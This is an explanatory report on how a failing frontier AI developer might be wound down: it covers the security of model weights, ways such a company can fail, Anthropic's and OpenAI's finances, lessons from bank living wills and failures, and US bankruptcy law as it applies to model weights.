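# Resolution planning and safe wind-down of a failing frontier AI developer

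## What would it mean for a frontier AI developer to fail?

Resolution is the managed closing, sale or restructuring of a failing firm to keep its essential functions running and protect outsiders from harm. The term comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, lawmakers in the United States and Europe gave public authorities wider powers to take over failing banks. They also required large banks to write resolution plans, or living wills, that set out in advance how they could be resolved. Most failing companies outside finance go through ordinary bankruptcy instead. In a liquidation, the company stops trading and a court-supervised official sells its assets to pay its creditors. In a reorganization, the company keeps operating under a court-approved plan that cuts or postpones its debts.

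A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. None has gone bankrupt, though the chatbot company Character.AI did in October 2026. The question of whether to extend the resolution planning used for banks to frontier developers is new, and little has been written about it. Much of the argument therefore has to draw on banking, nuclear power and energy supply.

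### What a failed developer leaves behind

A frontier developer's main product is a set of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights that took enormous computing power to train can be copied with almost none, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and it is too late to guard those. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on guarded servers and sell access over the internet.

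The safeguards around the weights are the filters, monitoring, access controls and staff that keep a model from being stolen, being misused or acting harmfully. The weights themselves also provide some protection, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. But someone who holds the weights can train much of that refusal away and run the model without the filters.

An AI developer can remain dangerous after it closes because its model weights can still be stolen. A thief or a departing engineer can copy them without removing anything, so the remaining staff may never learn of the loss, and the copy works for as long as someone has chips to run it on. Keeping the original secure costs wages every month, since people have to patch the servers, read the logs and cancel the passwords of colleagues who leave, and a company that has run out of money can't pay them. A closed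 chemical factory may leave poison in the ground, but production has ended, and the poison stays roughly where it was, where inspectors can find it. A shut nuclear plant, which needs paid guards for years after it last earned anything, is probably a closer comparison. A stolen model does become less dangerous as newer models overtake it and free ones catch up, because it adds less to what a criminal could get anyway.

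Bankruptcy lawyers have begun to look at these assets, mainly as things to sell. *The New Distressed Asset*, an article by the US law firm Spencer Fane, says a trained language model may be the most valuable single asset a bankrupt AI company has. It ranks contracts for servers and computing power close behind the company's accumulated data in value. The article covers privacy law, legal privilege and copyright, but not theft or misuse of the model.

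### Ways of failing

No law in force defines the failure of a frontier AI developer. The types of failure below are inferences from ordinary company law and the industry's history. The distinctions matter because each type leaves a different amount of time, money and staff for a safe wind-down.

A developer can fail by running out of cash, so that it can no longer pay its cloud providers and employees. Managers usually see this coming months ahead, but they have a strong incentive to spend that time looking for new investors and little incentive to set money aside for closing.

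A developer can fail because it owes more in court-ordered damages or a settlement than its assets are worth. If its model caused the harm, the company can no longer pay for safeguards just when the harm has shown that they are weak.

In a **distressed sale**, the company sells itself or its models under pressure, perhaps without ever entering bankruptcy. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, expects that a startup that stops growing will shut down or be forced to sell to owners who want to grow more aggressively. Such a sale would transfer the model weights to owners less willing to take precautions.

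**Loss of a license or of government permission.** The company has staff and cash, and may even be rich, but it is no longer allowed to carry on its main business.

In a **voluntary shutdown**, the owners decide to stop, perhaps because they think the work is too dangerous or too unprofitable. This should be the easiest kind of failure to manage well, because money is still available. The owners can largely choose how much of it to spend on security afterwards.

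A developer can also lose its key staff without closing. A rival hires them, perhaps pays for a license to the technology, and leaves behind a shell company that still holds the weights. Microsoft did roughly this with the startup Inflection AI in 2024. California, where many of these people work, does not enforce non-compete clauses, and Trout points to the week in November 2023 when more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. As long as the shell pays its bills, no creditor complains and no bankruptcy court takes charge, even though the people who knew how to guard the weights have left.

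One kind of failure can lead to another. For example, a lawsuit might frighten investors, the next funding round falls through, engineers take other offers, and the developer sells what remains to whoever will buy it quickly.

### How exposed are the leading developers?

Anthropic's finances are better documented than OpenAI's because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose them. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) took the main figures from its filing. OpenAI is still private, and its numbers become public through leaks. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) relied on people familiar with OpenAI's accounts, and *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) added the Financial Times's reporting on its losses and fundraising. The projected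 computing bill comes from an investor presentation described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17bn | $10bn |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567m | about $13.5bn |
| Future spending | $895.4bn committed, mostly for computing and infrastructure | $856bn projected for computing |
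| Cash position | $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September | expects to use up $45bn in 2026 and $40bn in 2027 |
| Valuation, early December | $1.4tn on the stock market | $1.25tn, sought in an unfinished funding round |

Anthropic's spending figure is the sum of commitments it has already made, while OpenAI's is a forecast that the company can abandon.

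Commitments to buy computing power could turn slower growth into insolvency, the state in which a company cannot pay its debts as they fall due or owes more than it owns. A developer has to reserve computing power years before it knows how many customers will want it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found at least $475bn of cloud purchases in the filing, much of which Anthropic must pay for even if its models are little used. Its income is far less certain. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let the customer cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to make its income more predictable by offering discounts to customers who sign for several years with a fixed minimum.

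On OpenAI's own forecast, the company could need far more cash than planned even if its revenue doubled. For 2027 it expects revenue of $105bn, three times the $35bn of 2026, and still expects to use up $40bn in cash, which implies spending of about $145bn. If revenue only doubled, to $70bn, and contracts prevented any cut in spending, the shortfall would be $75bn, nearly twice the planned amount. (This rough calculation treats revenue as cash received and all spending as fixed.) Investors or lenders would have to cover the shortfall just after the company had missed its revenue target by a third.

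Anthropic can cover its near-term commitments fairly comfortably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141bn, still held $131bn of it, and took in $3.9bn more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. The share sale then raised another $81bn at pricing, nearly all of it for the company itself, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. The proceeds and the September figure total roughly $225bn, about three times the roughly $70bn of commitments due within twelve months, before counting any revenue. But more than $800bn of the commitments come later, and Ortutay expects Anthropic's spending plans to use up its cash quickly if it cannot raise more soon. Part of the September figure is also a credit line, and lenders often attach conditions that a company in trouble no longer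 meets.

OpenAI looks weaker. It set out in September to raise $30bn, cut the target to $20bn, and had not closed the round by early December. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that investors complained of opaque accounts and fast spending. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Still, a company that struggles to raise money at one price can usually raise it at a lower one. At half the valuation it is asking for, OpenAI could raise $20bn by selling about 3% of its equity. Its revenue also rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

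The cloud companies Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft own stakes in developers that buy computing from them, so they would probably rather renegotiate a contract than push a customer into bankruptcy. Governments that depend on a developer's models might also intervene. Some developers are part of much larger groups. Alphabet, for example, can cover losses at Google DeepMind that would bankrupt an independent firm. If it stopped doing so, the result would be closer to a voluntary shutdown than to a bankruptcy.

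All these rescues depend on investors remaining confident in AI. If investors turn against AI as a whole, every developer will need money at the same time, and the most likely buyers will have losses of their own. Landymore describes a milder version in late 2026, with AI stocks falling on worries about spending and regulation. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is insolvent or, on these figures, about to be, but their survival depends on repeated fundraising at a scale that no industry has needed before.

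### A liability too large to pay

The best-known estimate of how large a claim would bankrupt a developer is about $20bn, but Trout did not calculate it as a threshold. He wanted to know what insurance could do for the industry, so he took the most cover that any company seems able to buy commercially, by stacking several policies of a few billion dollars each, and asked which developers could pay a claim of that size themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. For the startups, he found it very plausible that a sudden $20bn liability would mean bankruptcy "at least for the next few years", with Anthropic a possible exception because it might raise more money. He thought OpenAI could go either way, since its backers might put in more money or might rush to sell and force it to file for bankruptcy.

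Those judgments date from December 2025 and use still older figures, with Anthropic valued at about $60bn and OpenAI at $300bn. The estimate no longer fits Anthropic, which is now worth more than twenty times that earlier valuation and for which $20bn is about a seventh of the liquid funds it reported for September. For OpenAI, $20bn equals the entire funding round it has been struggling to close, or about five months of its current cash burn, so a claim of that size would do serious damage and might be fatal. Smaller developers such as Cohere, which had about $100m in annualized revenue when Trout wrote, probably remain as exposed as he thought.

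A catastrophe could cost more than $20bn, however. A claim would have to be around eleven times larger than that to exhaust Anthropic's liquid funds after the share sale, and the company does not rule out harm on that scale. Anthropic warns in its filing that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Existing policies almost certainly exclude several of the worst cases, including war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the developer would have to pay those claims itself.

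A developer brought down by a catastrophe would probably run out of cash before courts decided the victims' claims. Lawsuits over a disaster take years, while customers on usage contracts can leave the same week and investors can refuse the next funding round. The victims would then have to wait with the other creditors to be paid.

### Permission to operate

As of December 2026, no country appears to license frontier developers the way countries license banks, with a permit that a company needs to operate and that a supervisor can withdraw. The European Union's AI Act puts safety duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, and lets the European Commission demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model. China comes closer, since companies there must register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Both systems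 govern what a company offers but don't require a license to train a model or hold its weights, so a developer losing its license is hypothetical for now.

Governments can withdraw other kinds of permission, as the US government has done with Anthropic. In February 2026 President Trump announced that the whole federal government was to give up Anthropic's products. The company had refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Nolan notes the filing's warning that customers may delay or forgo purchases because of the dispute. Little damage is visible in the accounts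 so far. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6bn in the second quarter to $17bn in the third, while the dispute remained unresolved.

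## How do bank living wills work, and were they used when banks failed?

In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) takes over a failing bank and usually sells it within days. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the largest banks to write living wills, or plans for their own wind-down, and gave the FDIC a backup power to take over their parent companies. None of this law applies to AI developers. The routine takeover has worked for thousands of small banks, but living wills have a much weaker record. Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse both had plans on file when they collapsed in March 2023, and officials improvised rescues instead of following them.

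### From Friday to Monday

An ordinary company usually decides for itself when to file for bankruptcy, but a bank is closed by the authority that issued its charter (its license), and courts play almost no part in the process. The authority typically closes the bank on a Friday evening and names the FDIC as receiver. Over the weekend the FDIC arranges for someone to take over the accounts, and customers can use them again on Monday morning.

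Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, counts 3,520 bank failures since Congress created the FDIC in 1933, and only five years without one. In about 71% of these cases, the FDIC found a buyer that took on the deposits along with assets of the failed bank. In another 27%, it paid depositors out or moved their insured money to a healthy bank. The law requires the FDIC to choose the option that costs its Deposit Insurance Fund the least. Banks pay for the fund through regular fees.

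Speed matters because depositors can withdraw their money at any time. In the half century before 1933, unwinding a failed bank took about six years, and depositors got only part of their money back. Depositors who knew this had good reason to withdraw at the first rumor of trouble. Deposit insurance, now $250,000 per depositor at each bank, removes most of that reason. It also makes the weekend sale possible, because a bank whose customers kept withdrawing would have little left to sell.

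If no buyer is ready in time, the FDIC can create a bridge bank, a temporary bank that keeps the failed one's business and contracts going until a sale. Hill (2025), who currently heads the FDIC, compares a bridge bank to a melting ice cube in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, because deposits keep draining away and the business loses value while the government runs it. When IndyMac failed in 2008, customers withdrew almost $3bn from its government-run successor in two weeks. Hill would rather sell a failed bank over the weekend and keep the bridge bank as a fallback.

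If a bank's failure threatens the whole financial system, the FDIC may ignore the least-cost rule and protect even uninsured depositors. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, must recommend this, and the Treasury Secretary must approve it after consulting the President.

### What the largest banks must write

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires large banking groups to explain how they could go through ordinary bankruptcy without endangering the financial system. Congress first set the threshold at $50bn in assets and raised it to $250bn in 2018, though some smaller groups with large foreign or non-bank business still file. A plan has to describe:

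- the group's ownership structure, assets, debts and contracts
- its main trading partners, and who has a claim on which collateral
- how the insured bank is shielded from the group's riskier businesses
- the operations that the financial system could not do without, and a strategy for keeping them going during the bankruptcy

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review each plan and can jointly declare it "not credible". The group then has ninety days to revise it. If the revision also fails, the agencies can make the group hold more capital or cash, or limit its growth. After two more years without an acceptable plan, they can order it to sell parts of its business. Regulators can therefore penalize a group for a bad plan while the group is still healthy.

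In the first years, each filer spent between $500,000 and $105m annually on its plans, according to a government audit that Zhang cites, and the filer with the heaviest workload spent about a million hours a year on them. The FDIC collected 914 plans from 163 institutions between July 2012 and December 2023.

Those 914 include plans of another type, which the FDIC requires under its own regulation. These plans cover only the insured bank and describe how the FDIC could resolve it. Silicon Valley Bank had filed only this type of plan before it failed in 2023.

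| | 165(d) plan | Bank-level plan |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Dodd-Frank Act | FDIC regulation |
| Covers | the whole banking group | the insured bank alone |
| Procedure it prepares for | ordinary bankruptcy of the parent company | FDIC receivership of the bank |
| Who reviews it | Federal Reserve and FDIC | FDIC |
| Main size threshold | $250bn in assets | $50bn, with full plans from $100bn |

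### Taking over only the parent company

Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act gives the FDIC "orderly liquidation authority", the power to act as receiver for a large financial company whose ordinary bankruptcy would seriously damage the financial system. For a banking group, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend this step, and the Treasury Secretary must agree after consulting the President. They must consider whether the company is failing and whether a private rescue is available. Title II does not cover insured banks themselves, which stay under the ordinary FDIC procedure.

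A big banking group can contain thousands of separate companies in many countries, and separate insolvency proceedings for each would be chaotic. The FDIC therefore intends to take over only the parent company, a strategy known as single point of entry. The FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) explains how the agency would become receiver of the parent and replace its most senior managers. The FDIC would move the subsidiaries, which do nearly all the group's business, into a new bridge company, and they would stay open. The parent's shares and most of its debts would stay in the receivership. The bridge company would then sell or close some businesses and return the rest to private ownership, which would probably take nine months or longer.

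Suppose the parent's only asset is its ownership of subsidiaries worth $100bn, and it has borrowed $60bn from bondholders. The shareholders' stake is worth $40bn. If the subsidiaries lose $70bn, only $30bn remains. The shareholders lose everything, and the bondholders receive $30bn of securities in the restructured company, half of what the parent owed them. The subsidiaries' depositors and customers lose nothing.

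This works only if the parent's bondholders hold enough debt to absorb the losses, so regulators require the largest groups to issue a minimum amount of long-term debt. Other rules stop trading partners from canceling certain financial contracts merely because the parent has failed. The FDIC can also borrow cash from the Treasury through the Orderly Liquidation Fund, up to a limit set by the value of the failed company's assets. If the company can't repay the loan, other financial companies have to.

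Officials have never used Title II. Martin Gruenberg, then FDIC chairman, conceded in a speech reported by ABA Banking Journal (2024) that until the agency had resolved one of the largest US banks, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done".

### The rejections of 2016

The largest banking groups filed their first plans in 2012. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that plans from five of the eight US banks they class as systemically important worldwide did not meet the legal standard. The agencies published guidance on what the next plans should contain, and the banks largely followed it in their 2017 plans.

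The banks had to change their operations as well as their plans. The guidance called for them to estimate how much capital and cash each part of the group would need during a failure, and they built these estimates into their internal rules on when to prepare for bankruptcy. They also reorganized their subsidiaries to make the group easier to take apart. By 2019 all eight had adopted single point of entry as their strategy for bankruptcy too, in which only the parent files and the subsidiaries stay open.

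Jonathan Gould (2026), the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, considers the episode a regulatory failure. The agencies commented on the 2013 plans only in August 2014, clarified their comments in February 2015, and then judged the July 2015 plans against expectations they had never published. Gould objects that the guidance became binding in practice without going through the procedure for binding rules. He used to draft such plans for banks and knows the process well, but his account is openly hostile. Even by his account, the threat of sanctions changed how the banks organized themselves.

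### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served many technology companies, had about $200bn in assets. It filed its first bank-level plan in 2022. In the plan, the bank said it was unlikely to fail and gave the FDIC several ways to resolve it, including selling it whole or in parts.

More than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, and much of its money was in long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it needed to raise money to cover losses, and depositors began to run. California's regulator closed it that Friday and named the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC first set up an entity to give insured depositors access to their money. Under that arrangement, most of the bank's deposits would have been frozen.

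By Sunday, depositors were withdrawing from other banks of similar size. The authorities invoked the emergency exception and guaranteed every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The same day, the Federal Reserve opened a program offering one-year loans against collateral to the whole banking system. The FDIC moved Silicon Valley Bank's deposits into a bridge bank and on March 26 announced a sale to First Citizens, a North Carolina bank.

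The failure cost the Deposit Insurance Fund roughly $20bn, compared with $1bn or less in a typical year. The FDIC also needed a great deal of cash while it sold assets. As receiver, it assumed responsibility for $273bn in Federal Reserve loans to Silicon Valley Bank's and Signature's bridge banks and to First Republic, which failed a few weeks later. Hill notes that repaying the loans took nearly nine months, and that a penalty rate of one percentage point alone cost about $1bn.

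The 2022 plan included a sale to another bank as one option, and the FDIC eventually made such a sale, so Zhang's claim that regulators abandoned the plan is only partly fair. But the plan did not account for the run, the guarantee for uninsured depositors or the lending program.

Zhang also regards the case as a missed chance to try the Dodd-Frank tools, but the law does not support this view. The bank's parent was below the main threshold for a 165(d) plan, and Title II does not apply to insured banks. The FDIC considers regional banks best suited to an ordinary receivership, with the parent going into bankruptcy separately. Silicon Valley Bank's parent did file for bankruptcy, on March 17. The case is good evidence that a written plan did not prepare anyone for that weekend, but it is little evidence of whether single point of entry would work.

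### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse is the harder case for defenders of living wills. It was one of two Swiss banks that the authorities considered too big to fail, and it had performed badly for over a decade. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had prepared a single-point-of-entry strategy for it. A year before the bank collapsed, FINMA approved its emergency plans as "effective and ready to implement".

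After Silicon Valley Bank failed, customers ran on Credit Suisse too. On Sunday, March 19, 2023, the Swiss authorities announced that its rival UBS would take it over. Zhang lists what this took:

- The Swiss National Bank provided $108bn in cash support.
- The government promised to cover up to about $10bn of losses on Credit Suisse's bad assets.
- The authorities wiped out $17bn of Credit Suisse bonds, although its shareholders still received something. In a normal insolvency the shareholders lose everything first.
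- Shareholders got no vote, and the government waived competition law.

UBS gave up the loss guarantee that August without having drawn on it, so the rescue turned out cheaper than it had first looked. The rescue also left Switzerland with one giant bank, whose balance sheet was about twice the country's annual economic output.

The Financial Stability Board later concluded that Swiss authorities could have carried out the planned resolution. They feared that losses for bondholders would spread to other banks, and that customers would not trust a restructured Credit Suisse standing alone. The finance minister said that following the plan would have been legal but caused considerable economic damage.

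The plan also had an open legal question when a supervisor declared it ready. It depended on converting bonds into shares, and some of the bondholders were American. Hill recalls that staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission saw possible problems under US securities law. Regulators were still working on them in October 2025.

### Why officials may never use the tools

Zhang, a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes two arguments against the Dodd-Frank regime, and they are independent of each other.

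He argues that resolution is for a firm that is in trouble for reasons of its own. In his view, resolving one firm may keep its trouble from spreading, but it can't stop a general panic. He points to the measures that ended past panics, all of which covered the entire system: the review of the banking system before banks reopened in March 1933, the deposit insurance that Congress created later that year, the Federal Reserve's lending to whole markets in 2008, and its lending program in 2023.

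His historical examples of trouble at one firm fit this claim less well than he suggests. He cites Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that regulators saved in 1984, and Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that fourteen firms recapitalized with $3.6bn in 1998. Both cases show that targeted help for a single firm can contain the damage, but they were rescues, and neither firm went through anything like Title II of Dodd-Frank. At Continental Illinois, the FDIC promised to protect every depositor and creditor, which is what Dodd-Frank was meant to end.

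In 1974, regulators closed Herstatt, a small German bank, in the middle of the working day. Herstatt had already received currency from its trading partners but had not yet paid for it, and payments froze around the world. Waiting until the day's trades had settled might have prevented this, and a resolution plan can specify in advance what time of day to close.

Zhang also argues that officials chose a bailout out of fear. When bad news breaks, they can't tell whether one badly run firm is failing or a panic is starting. Silicon Valley Bank had unusual depositors and bond holdings, but every bank had lost money on bonds as interest rates rose, and wealthy investors such as David Sacks and Bill Ackman were publicly demanding a rescue. A bailout had worked before, while a failed attempt at something new could have caused a recession. Credit Suisse supports this argument well, because Zhang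 regards its problems as specific to that bank, and the Swiss authorities still set aside a finished plan.

If officials avoid the tool because nobody has used it, it will never be used, and each bailout will make investors more confident that there will be another.

### Practicing on smaller firms

Zhang's remedy is to use the tools first on firms whose failure would matter but would not bring down the financial system. He proposes that Congress lower the asset threshold from $250bn to somewhere between $10bn and $50bn. At $25bn, the regime would cover at least 85 bank holding companies. Regulators would learn little from going below $10bn, because the FDIC already closes banks of that size without trouble. It has handled 373 such failures since 2010, none with special treatment.

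He compares this with the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. In the 2008 crisis, the Fed took nine months to set up six programs, several of them from scratch. In 2020, using the old programs as templates, it launched thirteen in two months.

The comparison supports the general point that practice helps, but although a lower threshold would make more firms write plans, officials would still get no practice until one of those firms failed. Title II also requires officials to consider whether an ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability, and the bankruptcy of a $25bn company often would not. Congress would probably have to change that test as well, and Zhang himself thinks Congress is unlikely to act.

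### Does planning help if nobody follows the plan?

Defenders of living wills reply that writing one improves a bank even if the plan is never used. The FDIC credits the process with simpler corporate structures, better estimates of where cash and capital would be needed, and internal triggers that make managers act earlier. It also says regulators learned things about the links within and between banks that they could not have learned otherwise. All of this would help in a Title II takeover or an emergency sale as much as in the bankruptcy the plans describe.

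Zhang accepts that living wills push banks in the right direction but thinks the effect is tiny. A first plan costs more to prepare when a bank is more complex, which might encourage the bank to simplify, but later plans are mostly edits of earlier ones. He also questions how regulators who ignored the plans in 2023 can now tell a bank that its plan isn't credible.

Neither the FDIC nor Zhang has measured the benefit. The FDIC is describing the results of its own program, and Zhang offers no data on whether banks became simpler. The banks that reorganized after 2016 did so after regulators rejected their plans under threat of penalties, so the reorganizations are weak evidence that writing a plan is enough to change a bank.

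### The cutbacks of 2025 and 2026

After the bank failures of 2023, the FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $100 Billion or More* (2024) expanded the requirements for bank-level plans. But in April 2025, under new leadership, the agency dropped the requirement to build each plan around a bridge bank, along with much of the speculative analysis of how the bank might fail. It also waived the credibility test for plans, a test Hill calls highly subjective.

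On June 25, 2026, the FDIC's board voted unanimously to propose a much larger cut, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026). The proposal would raise the threshold from $50bn to $100bn and remove more than half of the required content, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026). Banks would supply the operational information that the FDIC needs to run or sell them, and would no longer write resolution strategies. KPMG (2026) notes that the FDIC excused banks from the bank-level plans due in October, and that the first filings under a new rule would come at least 270 days after it took effect.

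Hill's main reason is that information in an old plan, such as the required list of key employees, is of little use on the night a bank fails. The FDIC needs the bank to be able to produce an accurate list that night. The same goes for the data room, the online collection of documents that bidders study before making an offer. In June 2026 Hill proposed lower insurance fees for large banks that prove they can fill a data room quickly or give the FDIC temporary access to their systems (Orrick, *FDIC’s Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes*, 2026).

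Gould goes further and would abolish the bank-level plans. He argues that Congress never clearly authorized them and that the FDIC should not ask banks to do its job. He would keep the 165(d) plans, because the law requires them, but let banks file them only every five to ten years. He also cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Ohlrogge that bank failures have cost the FDIC at least $45bn more than necessary over fifteen years, and worries, without giving evidence, that planning contributed to this.

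Gould also cites a December 2024 finding by the FDIC's inspector general that the agency was not ready to resolve large regional banks consistently well. He takes this as a sign that the plans don't work. But the inspector general also wanted the plans improved, and blamed their weakness partly on a moratorium from 2018 to 2021 and on too few staff to review them. The program did not get a fair test, because regulators had suspended it until shortly before the crisis.

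The 165(d) plans continue for now, although the FDIC expects to discuss changes to that process too. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC sent comments to 15 banking groups in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026). *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering* (Bautzer, 2026) reports mixed outside reactions to the cutbacks. The cutbacks are the opposite of Zhang's remedy, which would bring more firms into the system.

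### Which parts depend on banking?

Everything below about AI is inference from the bank regime. Several features that make FDIC receivership work have no counterpart among frontier AI developers.

Deposit insurance keeps most bank customers calm over the weekend. An AI developer's customers have no such guarantee, but they also have less reason to rush to leave, because a business that switches to another model takes nothing from those who stay, whereas a depositor who withdraws early can leave less money for others. A failing developer's engineers are the people most likely to leave quickly, and insurance would not give them a reason to stay.

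The Deposit Insurance Fund spreads losses over thousands of banks. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so one failure would remove a large share of the contributors to any similar fund. Buyers would also be scarcer than for a failed bank, whose accounts and loans are familiar business to any other bank. The FDIC is fast because it has handled thousands of failures, most of them small. A public receiver for AI would have no such experience, and its first case might be a large one. Zhang's point about untested tools therefore applies even more strongly to AI.

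His point about general panics applies less to AI developers. Bank resolution has to restore confidence in the financial system, and rescuing one bank may not do that. The main safety task at a failed AI developer is to keep its model weights secure, which a receiver can do at one company even while investors flee the whole industry. Several failures at once would stretch the receiver's staff and money, but securing even one company's weights would still be worthwhile.

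Other features would work in almost any industry. An outside authority can decide when to step in, so that managers don't hold on until the money is gone. A bridge entity can keep a business running while its shareholders and lenders take the losses, and the law can stop suppliers from canceling contracts as soon as the owner fails. A bridge entity for an AI developer would still have the melting-ice-cube problem, probably in a worse form, because a model also loses value whenever a competitor releases a better one. Hill's preference for tested abilities over long documents also applies, since a receiver at any company needs to know who the key staff are and how to get into the systems.

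The main difference between a failing bank and a failing AI developer is how much damage officials can repair afterwards, since a government can guarantee deposits after a panic has started but has no comparable way to undo a theft of model weights. In March 2023, US authorities had no workable plan for the weekend, but they still stopped the bank run by Monday because they could guarantee deposits.

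## What would ordinary bankruptcy law do with an AI developer?

Congress excludes banks from the Bankruptcy Code, which is why the FDIC can take one over without going to court. AI developers are not excluded, so one that failed in the United States would go through the same courts as a retailer or an airline. Whoever ran the bankruptcy would try to get as much money as possible for the company's property, including the model weights. The company could pay to guard the weights only while it had cash that its lenders could not claim first.

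These rules are existing law, but how they would apply to model weights is mostly inference. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), an article by the US law firm Morgan Lewis, says that almost no bankruptcies so far show how courts will treat AI assets. The software company Builder.ai went bankrupt in 2025, but that case was mostly about alleged fraud and exaggerated claims of AI ability.

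### Chapter 11 and Chapter 7

Reorganizations and many sales of a company as a working business take place under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. The company's managers usually stay in charge, while the court and creditors oversee them. They can borrow new money by offering the new lender repayment ahead of most other creditors. Liquidations take place under Chapter 7, where the US Trustee, an office of the Justice Department, appoints a private trustee, often a lawyer or an accountant, to run the sale. A Chapter 11 case that runs out of money often becomes a Chapter 7 case.

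Chapter 7 is much worse for security than Chapter 11. In Chapter 11, the engineers who run the servers can keep their jobs. A Chapter 7 trustee takes over a company whose staff have just been laid off, and has to find out from them where the copies of the weights are and who has the passwords. The trustee can hire specialists or ask the court for permission to keep part of the business running for a while, but both cost money.

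Trustees, and managers acting in their place, have a duty to get as much as they reasonably can for the creditors. This gives them some incentive to protect the weights, because a buyer will pay more for a secret model than for one that criminals have posted online. But the expected sale price limits that incentive. Suppose a set of weights would sell for $10m and costs $2m a month to guard. If the sale takes longer than five months, guarding the weights costs the creditors more than the sale earns them, even if a theft could do billions of dollars of harm to other people.

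The same duty gives a trustee little reason to prefer a careful buyer to a careless one who pays more. Since copying weights costs almost nothing, the trustee might raise the most money by licensing them to several buyers, each of whom would hold another copy that someone could steal.

### What the estate owns

Under section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code, the estate includes nearly everything the company owned on the day it filed. Weights that a developer trained itself and kept secret would almost certainly be included. The Code lists trade secrets as intellectual property, but it is unsettled whether copyright also protects weights, which a training process produces without a human author.

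Ownership is harder to establish when a model contains other people's work. Morgan Lewis points out that a company's AI system may depend on licensed data, software or another firm's model weights. A developer that adapted a licensed model owns its own changes but only has permission to use the rest.

Section 365 governs what happens to that permission, and to any other contract under which both sides still have duties. The bankrupt company can keep a contract, transfer it to a buyer, or reject it. It can transfer most contracts even if their terms forbid it, but courts have held that it cannot transfer many non-exclusive licenses of intellectual property without the licensor's consent. Under the rule applied by the federal appeals courts that cover Delaware and California, a bankrupt company may be unable even to keep such a license, whether or not it wants to transfer it. Many AI companies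 are incorporated in Delaware or based in California, so the owner of one crucial component could block a rescue. A cautious owner might do so to stop a reckless sale, but most would probably ask for money in return for their consent.

Rejecting a contract means breaking it and leaving the other side with a claim for damages, which is usually among the last to be paid. For a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments, this would be one of the main attractions of bankruptcy. But the cloud providers whose contracts it wants to reject may also own the servers that hold its weights, so someone would have to move or delete the weights first. A provider generally can't cancel just because its customer has filed for bankruptcy, but it can insist on payment for what it supplies after the filing.

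Section 365(n) protects companies that license technology from the bankrupt firm. If the estate rejects the license, the holder can keep using the technology as it existed at the filing, provided it keeps paying royalties. The estate no longer has to supply updates or support. A business partner that already has a copy of the weights could therefore keep running the model, but with no one at the original developer to fix a newly discovered weakness. Customers who only send questions to a model over the internet hold no copy and probably get much less protection.

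### What regulators can still do

A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts lawsuits, debt collection and attempts to seize the company's property. A lender can't remove the servers without the judge's permission. This gives the company time to arrange a sale, and incidentally keeps creditors from taking the machines that hold the model weights.

Section 362(b)(4) exempts governments from the automatic stay when they are using their police and regulatory powers. An agency can continue safety proceedings against a bankrupt company and enforce an order to stop a dangerous practice. It can also ask a court to set a fine, but it can't collect the fine while the stay lasts. Complying with an order may still be expensive. In *Penn Terra* (1984), the appeals court that covers Delaware let Pennsylvania make a bankrupt coal company repair its mining sites, even though this would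 use money that creditors wanted.

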